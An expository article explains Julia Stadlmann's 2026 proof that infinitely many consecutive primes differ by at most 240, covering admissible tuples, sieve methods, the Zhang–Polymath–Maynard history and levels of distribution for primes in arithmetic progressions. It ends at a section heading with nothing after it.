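# Stadlmann's 2026 bound of 240 on gaps between primes, and how its proof works

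## What did Stadlmann prove?

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. The primes begin 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, and Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many of them. A prime gap is the difference between one prime and the next. Apart from the gap of 1 between 2 and 3, every gap is even, because every prime after 2 is odd. Two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 41 and 43, are called twin primes. The twin prime conjecture, which is still unproven, is that there are infinitely many such pairs.

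Since 2013 mathematicians have been able to prove weaker statements of the same form, with a larger number in place of 2, and much of the work since then has gone into bringing that number down. It stood at 246 from 2014 until the summer of 2026. Julia Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, then proved the following theorem:

> Infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 240.

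Stadlmann proved that H1 ≤ 240, where H1 is the smallest number that occurs infinitely often as the gap between consecutive primes. Equivalently, if pₙ is the nth prime, H1 is the lim inf of pₙ₊₁ − pₙ as n grows. The twin prime conjecture is that H1 = 2. Theorem 1 of the paper has the misprint "H_m ≤ 240", but the abstract has the correct H1. H_m is the corresponding quantity for m + 1 consecutive primes.

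The proof combines two kinds of results about how evenly the primes are spread among arithmetic progressions (sequences such as 3, 10, 17, 24, which advance by a fixed step). One is the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965, which applies to steps of any kind. The other is a family of newer estimates that allow larger steps, but only of a special kind. Earlier proofs of bounds on H1 relied on one or the other.

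Stadlmann posted the paper on arXiv, a server where mathematicians share papers before journals review them. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* gives the date as 31 August 2026. Many accounts say early September, because new papers usually reach arXiv's public listings a day or so after submission and the press took up the story that month. The University of Illinois lists her as a J.L. Doob Research Assistant Professor at Urbana-Champaign, who came there after a doctorate at Oxford under James Maynard and a year at Stanford. Kowal (2026), in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*, also places her at Illinois. Reports that place her at Oxford probably rely on the University of Oxford's old *Julia Stadlmann* page, which describes her as a fourth-year doctoral student. Her paper is also easy to confuse with Yitang Zhang's 2014 paper, which has the same title and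 was the first to show that H1 is finite.

### Close primes, however far out

Stadlmann proved that for every n there are primes p < q, with p at least n, such that q − p ≤ 240. The two primes need not be neighbours, because if other primes lie between them, the neighbouring ones are even closer together. Nearly all neighbouring primes among small numbers are within 240 of each other, but no list of examples, however long, can rule out that every gap beyond some point is larger than 240. The theorem does rule this out. The wording here follows Kim Morrison's statement of the older bound, 246, in *Bounded gaps between primes*, an entry in a collection of problems for the proof checker Lean.

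The theorem is nontrivial because primes become rarer as numbers grow. By the prime number theorem, the average gap between primes near x is about log x, where log is the natural logarithm. The average is about 14 near a million and about 230 near 10^100, and it passes 240 at around 10^104. Near 10^1000 the average is about 2,300, so a gap of 240 is roughly a tenth of the average. Near 10^10000, a gap of 240 is roughly a hundredth of the average.

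The average gap between primes can keep growing while small gaps still appear. In the sequence 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 16, 2, 32, ..., for example, the running average grows without limit, but 2 keeps coming back. If each number near 10^1000 had an independent 1 in 2,300 chance of being prime, about one gap in ten would be 240 or less. Further out, that share would fall towards zero, but there are infinitely many primes, and small gaps would never stop. Primes are not random, however, so this estimate cannot rule out a hidden regularity that keeps large primes far apart. Zhang's 2013 proof was the first to show that infinitely many gaps are smaller than some fixed number.

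Apart from the gap between 2 and 3, every gap between neighbouring primes is even, so a gap of at most 240 has one of 120 values. Since the theorem gives infinitely many such gaps, at least one of these values must occur infinitely often. The argument doesn't show which, as MathWorld points out for the older bound of 246, and it need not be 240 itself. Alphonse de Polignac conjectured in 1849 that every even number is a gap infinitely often, but nobody has proved this for any particular even number.

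A different question about prime gaps also made news in 2026, and it is easy to confuse the two. Gaps can be as large as one likes. There is no prime between 113 and 127, and for any n the numbers n! + 2, n! + 3, ..., n! + n are all composite, since the first is divisible by 2, the second by 3, and so on (n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n). So one can ask how large the largest gap among the primes up to X, written G(X), is bound to be. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reported an advance on this question by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, with a proof due to the model GPT-6 Astra, shows that for large X the value of G(X) is at least a constant times

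log X · (log₂ X)² · log₄ X / (log₃ X)²,

where log₂ X means log log X, log₃ X means log log log X, and so on. Here progress means a larger lower bound, and the bound is a function of X. In Stadlmann's problem progress means a smaller upper bound, and the bound is a fixed number.

The two problems also use remainders in opposite ways. Freiberg (2026), in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, explains that one route to large gaps is to choose one remainder for each prime up to some limit, so that every number in a long interval has at least one of the chosen remainders. This produces a run of integers that each have a small prime divisor, so none of them is prime. Finding small gaps requires a pattern of numbers that small primes cannot block.

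### Patterns that can hold many primes

Shifting the numbers 0, 2 and 4 by n gives n, n + 2 and n + 4. These are all prime when n = 3, which gives 3, 5 and 7, but for no other n. Divided by 3, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 leave remainders 0, 2 and 1, which are all the possible remainders. So for every n, one of the three shifted numbers is a multiple of 3, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself.

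Changing the last number from 4 to 6 gives 0, 2, 6. Divided by 3, these leave remainders 0, 2 and 0, so remainder 1 is unused. As a result, if n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, none of n, n + 2 and n + 6 is a multiple of 3. Since 0, 2 and 6 are all even, an odd n also avoids multiples of 2. Every prime from 5 up has at least five possible remainders, and three numbers cannot use them all. No prime therefore rules out this pattern, and there are many examples of it among the primes, including 5, 7, 11; 11, 13, 17; 17, 19, 23; and 41, 43, 47.

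A set of k distinct integers is an admissible k-tuple if, for every prime p, it leaves at least one remainder modulo p unused. For example, {0, 2, 6} is admissible, but {0, 2, 4} is not, because it covers every remainder modulo 3. Only primes up to k need checking, since k numbers cannot cover more than k remainders. For a 49-tuple, these are the fifteen primes from 2 to 47.

A pattern can consist entirely of primes infinitely often only if it is admissible. Leonard Dickson, and later G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, conjectured that every admissible pattern does. This would imply the twin prime conjecture, through the pair {0, 2}, but a proof is far out of reach. Sieve methods can prove a weaker version, which Lewulis (2026) states with two parameters in *Clusters of primes revisited*. DHL[k, j], named after the three mathematicians, is the claim that every admissible k-tuple has infinitely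 many translates (shifted copies n + h₁, ..., n + h_k) that contain at least j primes.

When j = k, this is the full conjecture for k-tuples. The case j = 1 follows easily from Euclid's theorem, since we can shift the pattern so that its first member is any prime we like. The first nontrivial case is j = 2. Here a smaller k makes the claim stronger, because a pattern with fewer numbers has fewer pairs that could both be prime. For example, DHL[49,2] implies DHL[50,2], because removing one number from an admissible 50-tuple leaves an admissible 49-tuple.

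### From 49 numbers to 240

Two primes in a translate of a tuple differ by at most the tuple's width, which is its largest member minus its smallest. DHL[k,2] therefore gives the best bound on prime gaps when applied to the narrowest admissible k-tuple, whose width is written H(k). For example, H(2) = 2 and H(3) = 6. The members of an admissible triple must all have the same parity, or they would cover both remainders modulo 2. The narrowest candidate starting at 0 is then {0, 2, 4}, which is not admissible because it covers all three remainders modulo 3.

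For larger k, consecutive primes easily give a decent tuple. For example, the 49 primes from 53 to 311 form an admissible tuple of width 258, because none of them leaves remainder 0 when divided by a prime up to 47. The smallest possible width is H(49) = 240 for 49 numbers and H(50) = 246 for 50, so further searching for narrow tuples cannot improve the result for pairs of primes. Lewulis notes that there is still room for improvement only when one wants three or more primes together.

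Stadlmann's theorem follows quickly from DHL[49,2] and these definitions. She uses a sieve to show that, for any admissible 49-tuple h₁ < ... < h₄₉, if x is sufficiently large, then at least two of the numbers n + h₁, ..., n + h₄₉ are prime for some n between x and 2x. Letting x grow gives infinitely many such n. We can choose a tuple of width 240, so the two primes differ by at most h₄₉ − h₁ = 240. Consecutive primes in the range from one to the other differ by no more than this, so H1 ≤ 240.

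The sieve does not determine which two of the 49 positions hold the primes. Most of the 1,176 pairs of positions are much closer together than 240, but the bound must cover the worst case, in which the primes are at the two ends.

### "The smallest possible improvement"

Stadlmann describes the step from 246 to 240 as the smallest possible improvement. A proof that goes through DHL[k,2] can only give a bound equal to one of the values H(k), and lowering k by one, from 50 to 49, takes the bound from H(50) = 246 to H(49) = 240. Lowering k to 48 would give 236. A bound of 244 or 242 would need a different kind of proof. For example, an argument that could exclude the two end positions of a 50-tuple might in principle give 244, but nobody has one.

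The improvement from 246 to 240 is modest, and Stadlmann presents it as a proof of concept for a method that she expects to go further. As evidence, she cites the amount of computation that the two records needed. Both proofs end with a search for a good function of many variables, built out of symmetric polynomials (polynomials that stay the same when the variables trade places), and allowing a higher degree gives the search more functions to choose from. The collaborative Polymath project allowed degrees up to 27 in its earlier proof of 246, while Stadlmann reached 240 with degrees no higher than 21. A better result from a smaller search suggests that the method could give a lower bound still, and she writes that limited time and computing resources kept her from pursuing one. Her main propositions are also considerably more general than the theorem requires, because she developed them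 with bounds below 240 in mind, and the proof of 240 uses only a simple special case.

The inference is reasonable, but the paper does not quantify how far the method would reach. Within days, others lowered the bound again, to values including 212 and 186. According to Kowal, her record lasted three days.

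## How did the bound fall from 70 million to 246?

Before anyone could prove a fixed bound, number theorists tried to show that infinitely many gaps are smaller than some fraction of the average gap, which is about log x near a large number x. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood reached the fraction 2/3 in 1926 by assuming the unproven generalized Riemann hypothesis. Paul Erdős did without that assumption in 1940, but his fraction was only slightly below 1. In 1965 Enrico Bombieri and Harold Davenport reached 1/2 by using the new Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem in place of the hypothesis. Helmut Maier lowered the fraction to 0.2484 in 1988. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım list these records in *Primes in Tuples I*, where they prove the result for every positive fraction, however small.

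In early 2005, as Soundararajan recounts in the survey *Small gaps between prime numbers*, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved that for every fraction, however small, infinitely many gaps are smaller than that fraction of the average. Earlier sieve weights favoured integers n for which all k of the numbers n + h₁, ..., n + h_k look prime. Their new weights allow the product of the k numbers to have a few more than k prime factors, so some of the numbers may be composite. In *Primes in Tuples II*, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım (2007) found infinitely many gaps not much larger than the square root of the average. But the square root of log x also grows without limit, so this still gave no fixed bound.

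They lacked information about primes in arithmetic progressions. Roughly, the primes have level of distribution θ if the primes up to x are spread evenly, on average, over progressions with steps (moduli) up to x^θ. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem gives every level below 1/2. Goldston and colleagues proved that any level above 1/2 would give a fixed bound on infinitely many gaps. A level of 0.971 would give a bound of 16, because every admissible 6-tuple would then contain two primes infinitely often. Peter Elliott and Heini Halberstam had conjectured that every level below 1 holds.

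They wrote that this put bounded gaps "within a hair's breadth", but they thought that getting past 1/2 would probably be very hard. They asked whether 1/2 was a true barrier or only a limit of their argument, and whether one could ever find three primes in a tuple.

### Zhang goes past one half

Bombieri, Étienne Fouvry, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved several results beyond 1/2 in the 1980s, but these kept the remainder fixed while the modulus varied. The remainders change with the modulus in the method of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, so the results did not apply to it.

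Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz noticed that it is enough to go past 1/2 only for smooth moduli, meaning moduli with no large prime factors. Their paper, "A smoothed GPY sieve", appeared on arXiv in February 2006. Pintz (2014), in *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*, points out that Yitang Zhang had the idea of using such a sieve more than six years later, on 3 July 2012. Motohashi and Pintz had not proved the distribution estimate that the sieve required, which was the hard part.

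Zhang proved it for smooth moduli, reaching a level of 1/2 + 1/584 with remainders of the kind the sieve needs. From this he deduced that every admissible tuple of 3,500,000 numbers has infinitely many translates containing at least two primes, and his abstract gives the resulting bound on gaps as 7 × 10⁷. According to Sutherland's *New bounds on gaps between primes* (2013), the *Annals of Mathematics* received the paper on 17 April 2013 and accepted it on 21 May. Zhang, who was at the University of New Hampshire, had published little in the area for over a decade.

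### From 70,000,000 to 4,680 in one summer

Zhang did not try to make the bound small, and said so in the paper. Other mathematicians began to improve it within a week. At first they only looked for narrower tuples with the same number of elements as his, 3,500,000. Mark Lewko replaced one crude estimate and got 63,374,611, Tim Trudgian got 59,874,594, and Scott Morrison used a computer to reach 59,470,640 on 30 May. Terence Tao recalls in Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, that ten minutes of work offered a chance at a world record, however short-lived.

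The discussion under Morrison's blog post became the eighth project in Polymath, a series of open online collaborations that Timothy Gowers started in 2009. Some participants improved the distribution estimates, others turned those estimates into a value of k, and others searched for the narrowest tuple with k members. Since each group could immediately use the others' latest numbers, the record fell almost daily for several weeks.

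The project's wiki shows where the gains came from. By 3 June, tighter estimates of Zhang's error terms and a more efficient way of finding two primes in a tuple had brought k down from 3,500,000 to 341,640. Two days later, choosing the best function for the sieve cut k to 34,429 and the bound to about 388,000. Much of the later progress came from stronger distribution estimates and Pintz's more efficient way of truncating the sieve. On 21 June, k was 1,467 and the bound was 12,042. By late July, k had reached 632, which gives the final bound of 4,680.

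In *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type*, Polymath (2014) raised the level for smooth moduli to 1/2 + 7/300, nearly fourteen times as far above 1/2 as Zhang's. The strongest version uses Pierre Deligne's theorems on sums over finite fields. Without those theorems, the bound is 14,994, according to a provisional entry on the wiki. The project's first full write-up was 163 pages long, compared with 53 for Zhang's paper.

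### Maynard does without the new theorems

The participants were still proofreading in late October 2013 when James Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600. In *Small gaps between primes* (2013), Maynard used none of Zhang's methods. He needed only one result about primes in arithmetic progressions, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which was then almost fifty years old.

Maynard let the weight of n depend on a divisor of each of the numbers n + h₁, ..., n + h_k separately, whereas Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had used divisors of their product. Atle Selberg had suggested weights of this form, and Goldston and Yıldırım had tried them with much shorter divisors. The extra freedom allowed Maynard to show that every admissible 105-tuple contains two primes infinitely often. The narrowest such tuple available to him has width 600.

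Maynard's choice of weights also made it possible to prove bounded gaps without passing the barrier at 1/2. His method works with any positive level of distribution, though a lower level gives a larger bound. Alfréd Rényi had proved a positive level in 1947–48, so mathematicians had in a sense known enough about primes in progressions for more than sixty years, but had lacked a good enough sieve.

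Tao independently found much the same argument at about the same time, but without Maynard's precise numerical results. They agreed to publish separately and then work together on a second phase of the Polymath project.

### How Polymath reached 246

Maynard expected that combining Zhang's ideas with the new weights would lower the bound below 600. This proved hard for pairs of primes. A level above 1/2 lets the weights use longer products of divisors, but the restriction to smooth moduli forbids large prime factors in those products. Stadlmann explains that, in Polymath's approach, the restriction weakens the result more than the higher level improves it when one wants only two primes. Polymath (2014), in *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*, tried several other combinations, but they either gave no better numbers or needed computations that were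 out of reach.

The project therefore went back to the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and tried to get more from Maynard's method. Faster code and larger computations cut the bound from 600 to 300. For each k, the method depends on a number M_k, which measures how well the best weights perform. With the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, M_k must exceed 4. Polymath showed that it does for k = 54, which gives a bound of 270. But Polymath also proved that M_k is at most k log k/(k − 1), which is about 3.99 when k = 50, so more computing could not have reached k = 50 without a change to the weights.

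The project found a way around this limit while working on a conditional problem. Maynard had shown that H1 ≤ 12 if the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, and the project spent weeks trying to improve on that. It then found the epsilon enlargement, which lets the weights extend slightly past their old limit, a gain that outweighs the loss of part of the contribution from primes. Under a stronger, generalized form of the conjecture, the bound fell to 8 and, after further refinements, to 6. Sieve methods alone cannot give a smaller bound because of a known obstruction called the parity problem.

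The device gave a smaller gain for the unconditional bound, but enough to reach k = 50. Ben Green's lecture notes from February 2014, also titled *Bounded gaps between primes*, give the bound as 252, the width of the narrowest admissible 51-tuple. By early May the bound was 246. Going further seemed to require enormous computations, and the participants decided to stop and write up the result.

| Date | Proof | Bound on H1 | k | Result used about primes in progressions |
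|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Goldston and colleagues | none, but gaps below any fraction of the average | – | Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem |
| May 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | level 1/2 + 1/584, smooth moduli |
| October 2013 | Polymath, first phase | 4,680 | 632 | levels up to 1/2 + 7/300, smooth moduli |
| November 2013 | Maynard | 600 | 105 | Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem |
| 2014 | Polymath, second phase | 246 | 50 | Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem |

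### Longer runs of primes

After Maynard's result, Polymath described part of its own first paper as "essentially obsolete". But the distribution estimates still help in finding three or more primes close together, where the quantity to bound is H_m, the counterpart of H1 for m + 1 consecutive primes.

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım could not bound H₂ even under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, and neither Zhang's proof nor the first phase of Polymath gave a bound for it. Maynard bounded H_m for every m by a constant times m³e^(4m), and Tao again had a similar result. Under the prime tuples conjecture, H_m would be far smaller, about m log m.

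These longer runs need much larger tuples, which changes the trade-off between a higher level and the restriction to smooth moduli. Polymath needed 35,410 numbers to guarantee three primes, compared with 50 for two. When so many numbers share the available divisors, most of the divisors are small anyway, so excluding large prime factors loses little. Polymath's calculations give H₂ ≤ 474,266 with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem alone and H₂ ≤ 398,130 with the estimates for smooth moduli, an improvement of about 16 percent.

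For large m, the bound on H_m grows like e^(cm), apart from smaller factors, with c = 2/θ, where θ is the level of distribution. A level of 1/2 gives Maynard's c = 4, and Polymath's level of 1/2 + 7/300 lowers c to 600/157, or about 3.822. Roger Baker and Alastair Irving then lowered c to 3.815 without raising the level, by using Harman's sieve, which replaces the primes with a smaller function that is easier to control in progressions.

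Stadlmann (2023) improved the level itself in *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes*. Polymath's estimates had reached their limit in one particular kind of sum, and she found a way to exploit an averaging in it that Polymath had left unused. This raised the level for smooth moduli to 1/2 + 1/40. On its own the new level gives c = 80/21, about 3.81, and with Harman's sieve she reached 3.8075. The bounds for short runs fell as well:

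| Primes in the run | Quantity | Polymath, 2014 | Stadlmann, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | H₂ | 398,130 | 396,504 |
| 4 | H₃ | 24,797,814 | 24,407,016 |
| 5 | H₄ | 1,431,556,072 | 1,391,051,532 |
| 6 | H₅ | 80,550,202,480 | 77,510,685,234 |

These gains are modest, less than half a percent for three primes and nearly 4 percent for six, and the bound for two primes stayed at 246. Stadlmann's proof of 240 applies both tools, the estimates for smooth moduli and Harman's sieve, to the case of two primes.

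## How evenly are primes spread over arithmetic progressions?

The arithmetic progression with modulus q and remainder a consists of the numbers a, a + q, a + 2q and so on. If a and q have a common factor greater than 1, that factor divides every term, so the progression contains at most one prime. The question of even spread therefore concerns only the remainders coprime to q, which are those that share no factor greater than 1 with q. Euler's function φ(q) is the number of these remainders. For q = 4 they are 1 and 3, so φ(4) = 2.

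There are 25 primes up to 100, and one of them is 2. Of the other 24, eleven leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (5, 13, 17, 29, 37, 41, 53, 61, 73, 89 and 97) and thirteen leave remainder 3. An even split would be 12 and 12. The error for one progression is the actual count minus the even share:

E(x; q, a) = #{primes p ≤ x with p ≡ a mod q} − (1/φ(q)) · #{primes p ≤ x that do not divide q}

Here # means "the number of", and p ≡ a mod q means that p − a is a multiple of q. In the example, E(100; 4, 1) = −1 and E(100; 4, 3) = 1.

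With a larger modulus, more progressions have to share the same primes:

| Modulus q | Progressions, φ(q) | Even share of the primes up to 100 | Actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 11 and 13 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.75 | 5, 5, 6 and 7 |
| 30 | 8 | 2.75 | from 2 to 4 |
| 97 | 96 | 0.25 | 1 in 24 progressions, 0 in the other 72 |

For modulus 30 the largest error is 1.25, almost half the even share. For modulus 97 an even spread is impossible, because there are more progressions than primes. The question is therefore how fast q can grow with x while the primes stay evenly spread. Proofs of small gaps need large moduli because their sieve weights depend on divisors of the numbers n + h₁, ..., n + h_k, and products of these divisors become the moduli.

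### Averaging over the moduli

The sieve uses a huge number of moduli at once, and it can tolerate a few bad ones. The primes have level of distribution θ if, for every ε > 0 and every A > 0, there is a constant C such that, for all x ≥ 2,

Σ max |E(x; q, a)| ≤ C · x / (log x)^A,

where the sum runs over all moduli q ≤ x^(θ−ε), and the maximum is over the remainders a coprime to q.

The even share for modulus q is about x/(φ(q) log x). If every error were as large as the even share, the errors would sum to order x, because the sum of 1/φ(q) over these moduli grows like log x, which cancels the log x in the denominator. A level of distribution θ therefore means that the errors are, on average, smaller than the even share by any fixed power of log x. Some moduli may still have large errors, but they make up a vanishing proportion of the moduli.

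### The generalised Riemann hypothesis

For a fixed modulus q, the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions guarantees an even spread as x grows. If q grows too, the classical result is the Siegel–Walfisz theorem, which allows q to be as large as any fixed power of log x. This range is very short, since near x = 10^1000 the fifth power of log x is about 6 × 10^16, while x^(1/2) is 10^500. Soundararajan points out that the theorem also involves a constant that its proof gives no way to compute.

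The generalised Riemann hypothesis gives a much longer range. It concerns Dirichlet characters, which are functions χ that repeat with period q and satisfy χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). Their values are complex numbers of absolute value 1 at numbers coprime to q, and 0 elsewhere. There are φ(q) characters modulo q. To count the primes up to x in the progression a modulo q, one can add up χ(p) over all primes p ≤ x for each character, multiply each sum by a number of absolute value 1 that depends on a, and then average over the φ(q) characters. The trivial character, which is 1 at every number coprime to q, contributes the even share, and the other characters contribute the error.

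Each character has a Dirichlet L-function, L(s, χ) = Σ χ(n)/n^s, whose zeros determine how large its sum over primes can be. The hypothesis is that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. It follows that each nontrivial character's sum is at most a constant times x^(1/2) log x. The error is an average of such sums, so it satisfies the same bound:

|E(x; q, a)| ≤ C x^(1/2) log x for every q ≤ x.

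For more than a century this bound depended on an unproven hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks, including one with a second, independently written checking program, finished the next day without errors.

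The new theorem applies to each modulus individually, but the even share shrinks as q grows while the theorem's bound on the error does not. Take x = 10^100 and a prime q near 10^40. The even share is about 4 × 10^57 and x^(1/2) log x is about 2 × 10^52, so the theorem gives an accurate count. For a prime q near 10^60, the even share drops to about 4 × 10^37 while the bound is unchanged, so the theorem can't show that the progression contains a prime. The even share and the bound are equal near q = x^(1/2), up to powers of log x.

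Adding the bound over all q ≤ x^(1/2−ε) gives at most C x^(1−ε) log x, which is small enough for a level of distribution of 1/2. But the primes were already known to have this level, and the sieve needs only the average over q, so proving the generalised Riemann hypothesis does not by itself lower H1.

### Why the barrier is at x^(1/2)

The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem gives the level 1/2 without any hypothesis. Its exact statement is that for every A there are constants B and C such that

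Σ max |E(x; q, a)| ≤ C · x / (log x)^A,

where the sum now runs over all q ≤ x^(1/2)/(log x)^B. Soundararajan gives B = 24A + 46 as one possible choice. He describes the theorem as the generalised Riemann hypothesis "on average", because the typical error it allows is as small as the hypothesis would give, apart from powers of log x.

As Polymath explain, the limit at x^(1/2) comes from the large sieve inequality, one of the main tools in the proof. For any numbers c₁, ..., c_N, the inequality is

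Σ |c₁χ(1) + ... + c_Nχ(N)|² ≤ (N + Q²) · (|c₁|² + ... + |c_N|²),

where the sum on the left runs over all primitive characters (those that don't come from a smaller modulus) with moduli up to Q. There are roughly Q² of these characters, up to a constant factor. If the terms of each character sum behaved like random numbers, then each squared sum would be about |c₁|² + ... + |c_N|², and together they would contribute the Q² term. So once Q is larger than N^(1/2), the inequality gives little more than what one would expect from random behaviour.

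A rough count shows why even this is not enough. Suppose every nontrivial character's sum over primes has size about x^(1/2). If one bounds each sum separately, the error could be as large as x^(1/2) for one modulus and Q · x^(1/2) in total over Q moduli, which is smaller than x only when Q is below x^(1/2). The generalised Riemann hypothesis does not get past x^(1/2) for the same reason. To go further, one would have to show that the contributions of different characters to the same progression largely cancel.

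Hugh Montgomery conjectured that the primes up to x are spread evenly over the remainders coprime to q, with an error of at most about x^(1/2)/q^(1/2) for each remainder, up to a factor x^ε. This is stronger than the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and it implies the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture that the primes have every level of distribution below 1. Even for q near x^0.9, an even share of the primes for each remainder is about x^0.1/log x, which still grows with x, and there is no known reason for the primes to be concentrated in some remainders. But nobody has proved any level above 1/2 when all moduli are allowed.

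### Restricting the moduli

Number theorists have proved exponents above 1/2 for weaker versions of the inequality. Stadlmann lists 9/17 from Fouvry and Iwaniec, 4/7 from Bombieri, Friedlander and Iwaniec, and 5/8 from a more recent paper by Alexandru Pascadi. These versions keep the remainder a fixed while q varies, and they replace the absolute values in the sum with coefficients of a special form, so errors for different moduli can cancel.

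The sieve needs an estimate for remainders that vary with the modulus q. Suppose that n + h_j is prime and that a prime factor p of q divides n + h_i. Then n + h_j leaves the same remainder modulo p as h_j − h_i. For another prime factor of q, i may be different. The estimate must therefore allow a choice of remainder a_p for each prime p, with a_p not divisible by p, and its constant must not depend on these choices. If q is squarefree, meaning that it is not divisible by the square of any prime, the Chinese remainder theorem combines the choices for its prime factors into a single remainder a_q modulo q.

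Zhang's estimate for smooth moduli is of this kind. A number is x^δ-smooth if all its prime factors are smaller than x^δ. In the form that Polymath later proved, the estimate is

Σ |E(x; q, a_q)| ≤ C · x / (log x)^A,

where the sum runs over squarefree, x^δ-smooth moduli q ≤ x^(θ−ε), and δ is a small positive number that depends on ε. Zhang's own version applies only to remainders that are roots of a polynomial built from the tuple, which is all his sieve needed.

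This restriction excludes most moduli. For example, if x = 10^1000 and δ = 0.01, every prime factor must be below 10^10, so a modulus near 10^510 must have more than fifty prime factors. Most numbers of that size have a much larger prime factor.

### Factors of any size

A smooth number has only small prime factors, so it has a divisor close to any size up to the number itself. For example, 30030 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 has a divisor between R/13 and R for every R from 1 to 30030. If its largest divisor up to R were smaller than R/13, multiplying that divisor by another prime factor of 30030 would give a larger divisor still below R. When R is 100, the largest divisor is 91. The neighbouring number 30029 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself.

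To use this flexibility, Zhang and Polymath first break the primes into convolutions, using an identity due to Roger Heath-Brown. The convolution of two sequences α and β at an integer k is the sum of α(m)β(n) over all ways of writing k as a product mn. They then only need to show that each convolution is evenly spread over progressions. Zhang sorts the difficult cases into three types. Type I and Type II sums involve two irregular sequences, whose lengths are moderately different in Type I and nearly equal in Type II. Type III sums involve three long, smoothly varying sequences and a short irregular one.

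In a Type I sum, m has size M and n has size N, where MN is about x and N is smaller than M. The sum is restricted to mn ≡ a mod q, and almost nothing is known about the coefficients α(m). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of a sum of products by the product of two sums of squares, removes α from the problem. For each pair n, n', it leaves a sum over m that contains only explicit functions. Green's lecture notes show this step in a simplified version.

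The sizes of the factors of q matter at this step. If q = rs, we can apply Cauchy–Schwarz so that the two copies of n, called n and n', share the factor r but may have different factors s and s'. Then m has to satisfy congruences modulo r, s and s', which combine into one modulo rss'. If q is about x^(1/2+2ω), where ω is a small positive number, then rss' is about x^(1+4ω)/r. A larger r helps by making the combined modulus smaller. But n and n' must be congruent modulo r, so if r is larger than N, then n = n', and such "diagonal" pairs give no cancellation.

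The best choice is therefore an r just below N. In Stadlmann's version, r lies within a factor of about x^δ of N. The combined modulus is then only about x^(4ω) times the length of the sum over m, so the sum covers a sizeable part of a full period. The proof must handle many values of N, so the moduli need divisors of many sizes. A prime modulus q allows only r = 1 or r = q, and neither works.

This leaves exponential sums, which are sums of complex numbers of absolute value 1 whose directions depend on fractions modulo the combined modulus. If the directions are spread out well enough, the terms largely cancel. For example, André Weil showed that a Kloosterman sum modulo a prime p, which has p − 1 terms, is at most 2p^(1/2) in absolute value. Pierre Deligne's theorems give bounds of the same strength for many sums in several variables.

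Smoothness helps again in Zhang's treatment of the Type III sums. According to Green, a sum over three variables modulo d has about d³ terms but a bound of about d^(3/2). That is normally the best one can hope for, but it falls just short of making up for losses earlier in the argument. Zhang wrote d = rs and shifted one of the variables by multiples of r. The part of the sum modulo r then takes a simpler form and is only about r in size, so the bound improves from (rs)^(3/2) to s^(3/2) · r. This saving of r^(1/2) was enough to make up for the earlier losses.

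### Dense divisibility and the level it allows

These arguments use the divisors of q, and smoothness is one way to guarantee enough of them. Polymath introduced a weaker condition. A number n is y-densely divisible if, for every R from 1 to n, it has a divisor between R/y and R. The number 6 is 2-densely divisible, because its divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none is more than twice the one before. But it is not 2-smooth, because it has the prime factor 3. The number 10 is not 2-densely divisible, because its divisors are 1, 2, 5 and 10, and 5 is more than twice 2.

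Polymath defined multiple dense divisibility for steps that split a modulus and then split one of its factors. Every number is 0-tuply y-densely divisible. For i ≥ 1, a number n is i-tuply y-densely divisible if, for every such R and all j, k ≥ 0 with j + k = i − 1, one can write n = qr with r between R/y and R, where q is j-tuply and r is k-tuply y-densely divisible. A doubly densely divisible number can therefore be split near any size so that r can be split again, and can also be split, perhaps differently, so that q can. Every y-smooth number satisfies the condition for every i.

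Polymath proved the estimate for fourfold x^δ-densely divisible moduli up to x^(1/2+2ω) whenever 600ω + 180δ < 7. As δ approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1/2 + 7/300. With δ = 0.01 it is only about 1/2 + 0.0173, so allowing larger prime factors lowers the exponent. With Weil's bounds but not Deligne's, double dense divisibility is enough, and the condition is 168ω + 48δ < 1. This gives exponents up to 1/2 + 1/84.

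| Result | Level of distribution | Moduli |
|---|---|---|
| Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, 1965 | 1/2 | all |
| Zhang, 2013 | 1/2 + 1/584 ≈ 0.5017 | smooth |
| Polymath, without Deligne's theorems | 1/2 + 1/84 ≈ 0.5119 | smooth |
| Polymath, with Deligne's theorems | 1/2 + 7/300 ≈ 0.5233 | smooth |
| Stadlmann, revised version 2025 | 1/2 + 1/40 = 0.525 | smooth |
| Elliott–Halberstam conjecture | 1 | all |

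For x = 10^1000, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli up to nearly 10^500, and Stadlmann's estimate covers smooth moduli up to nearly 10^525.

### From 7/300 to 1/40

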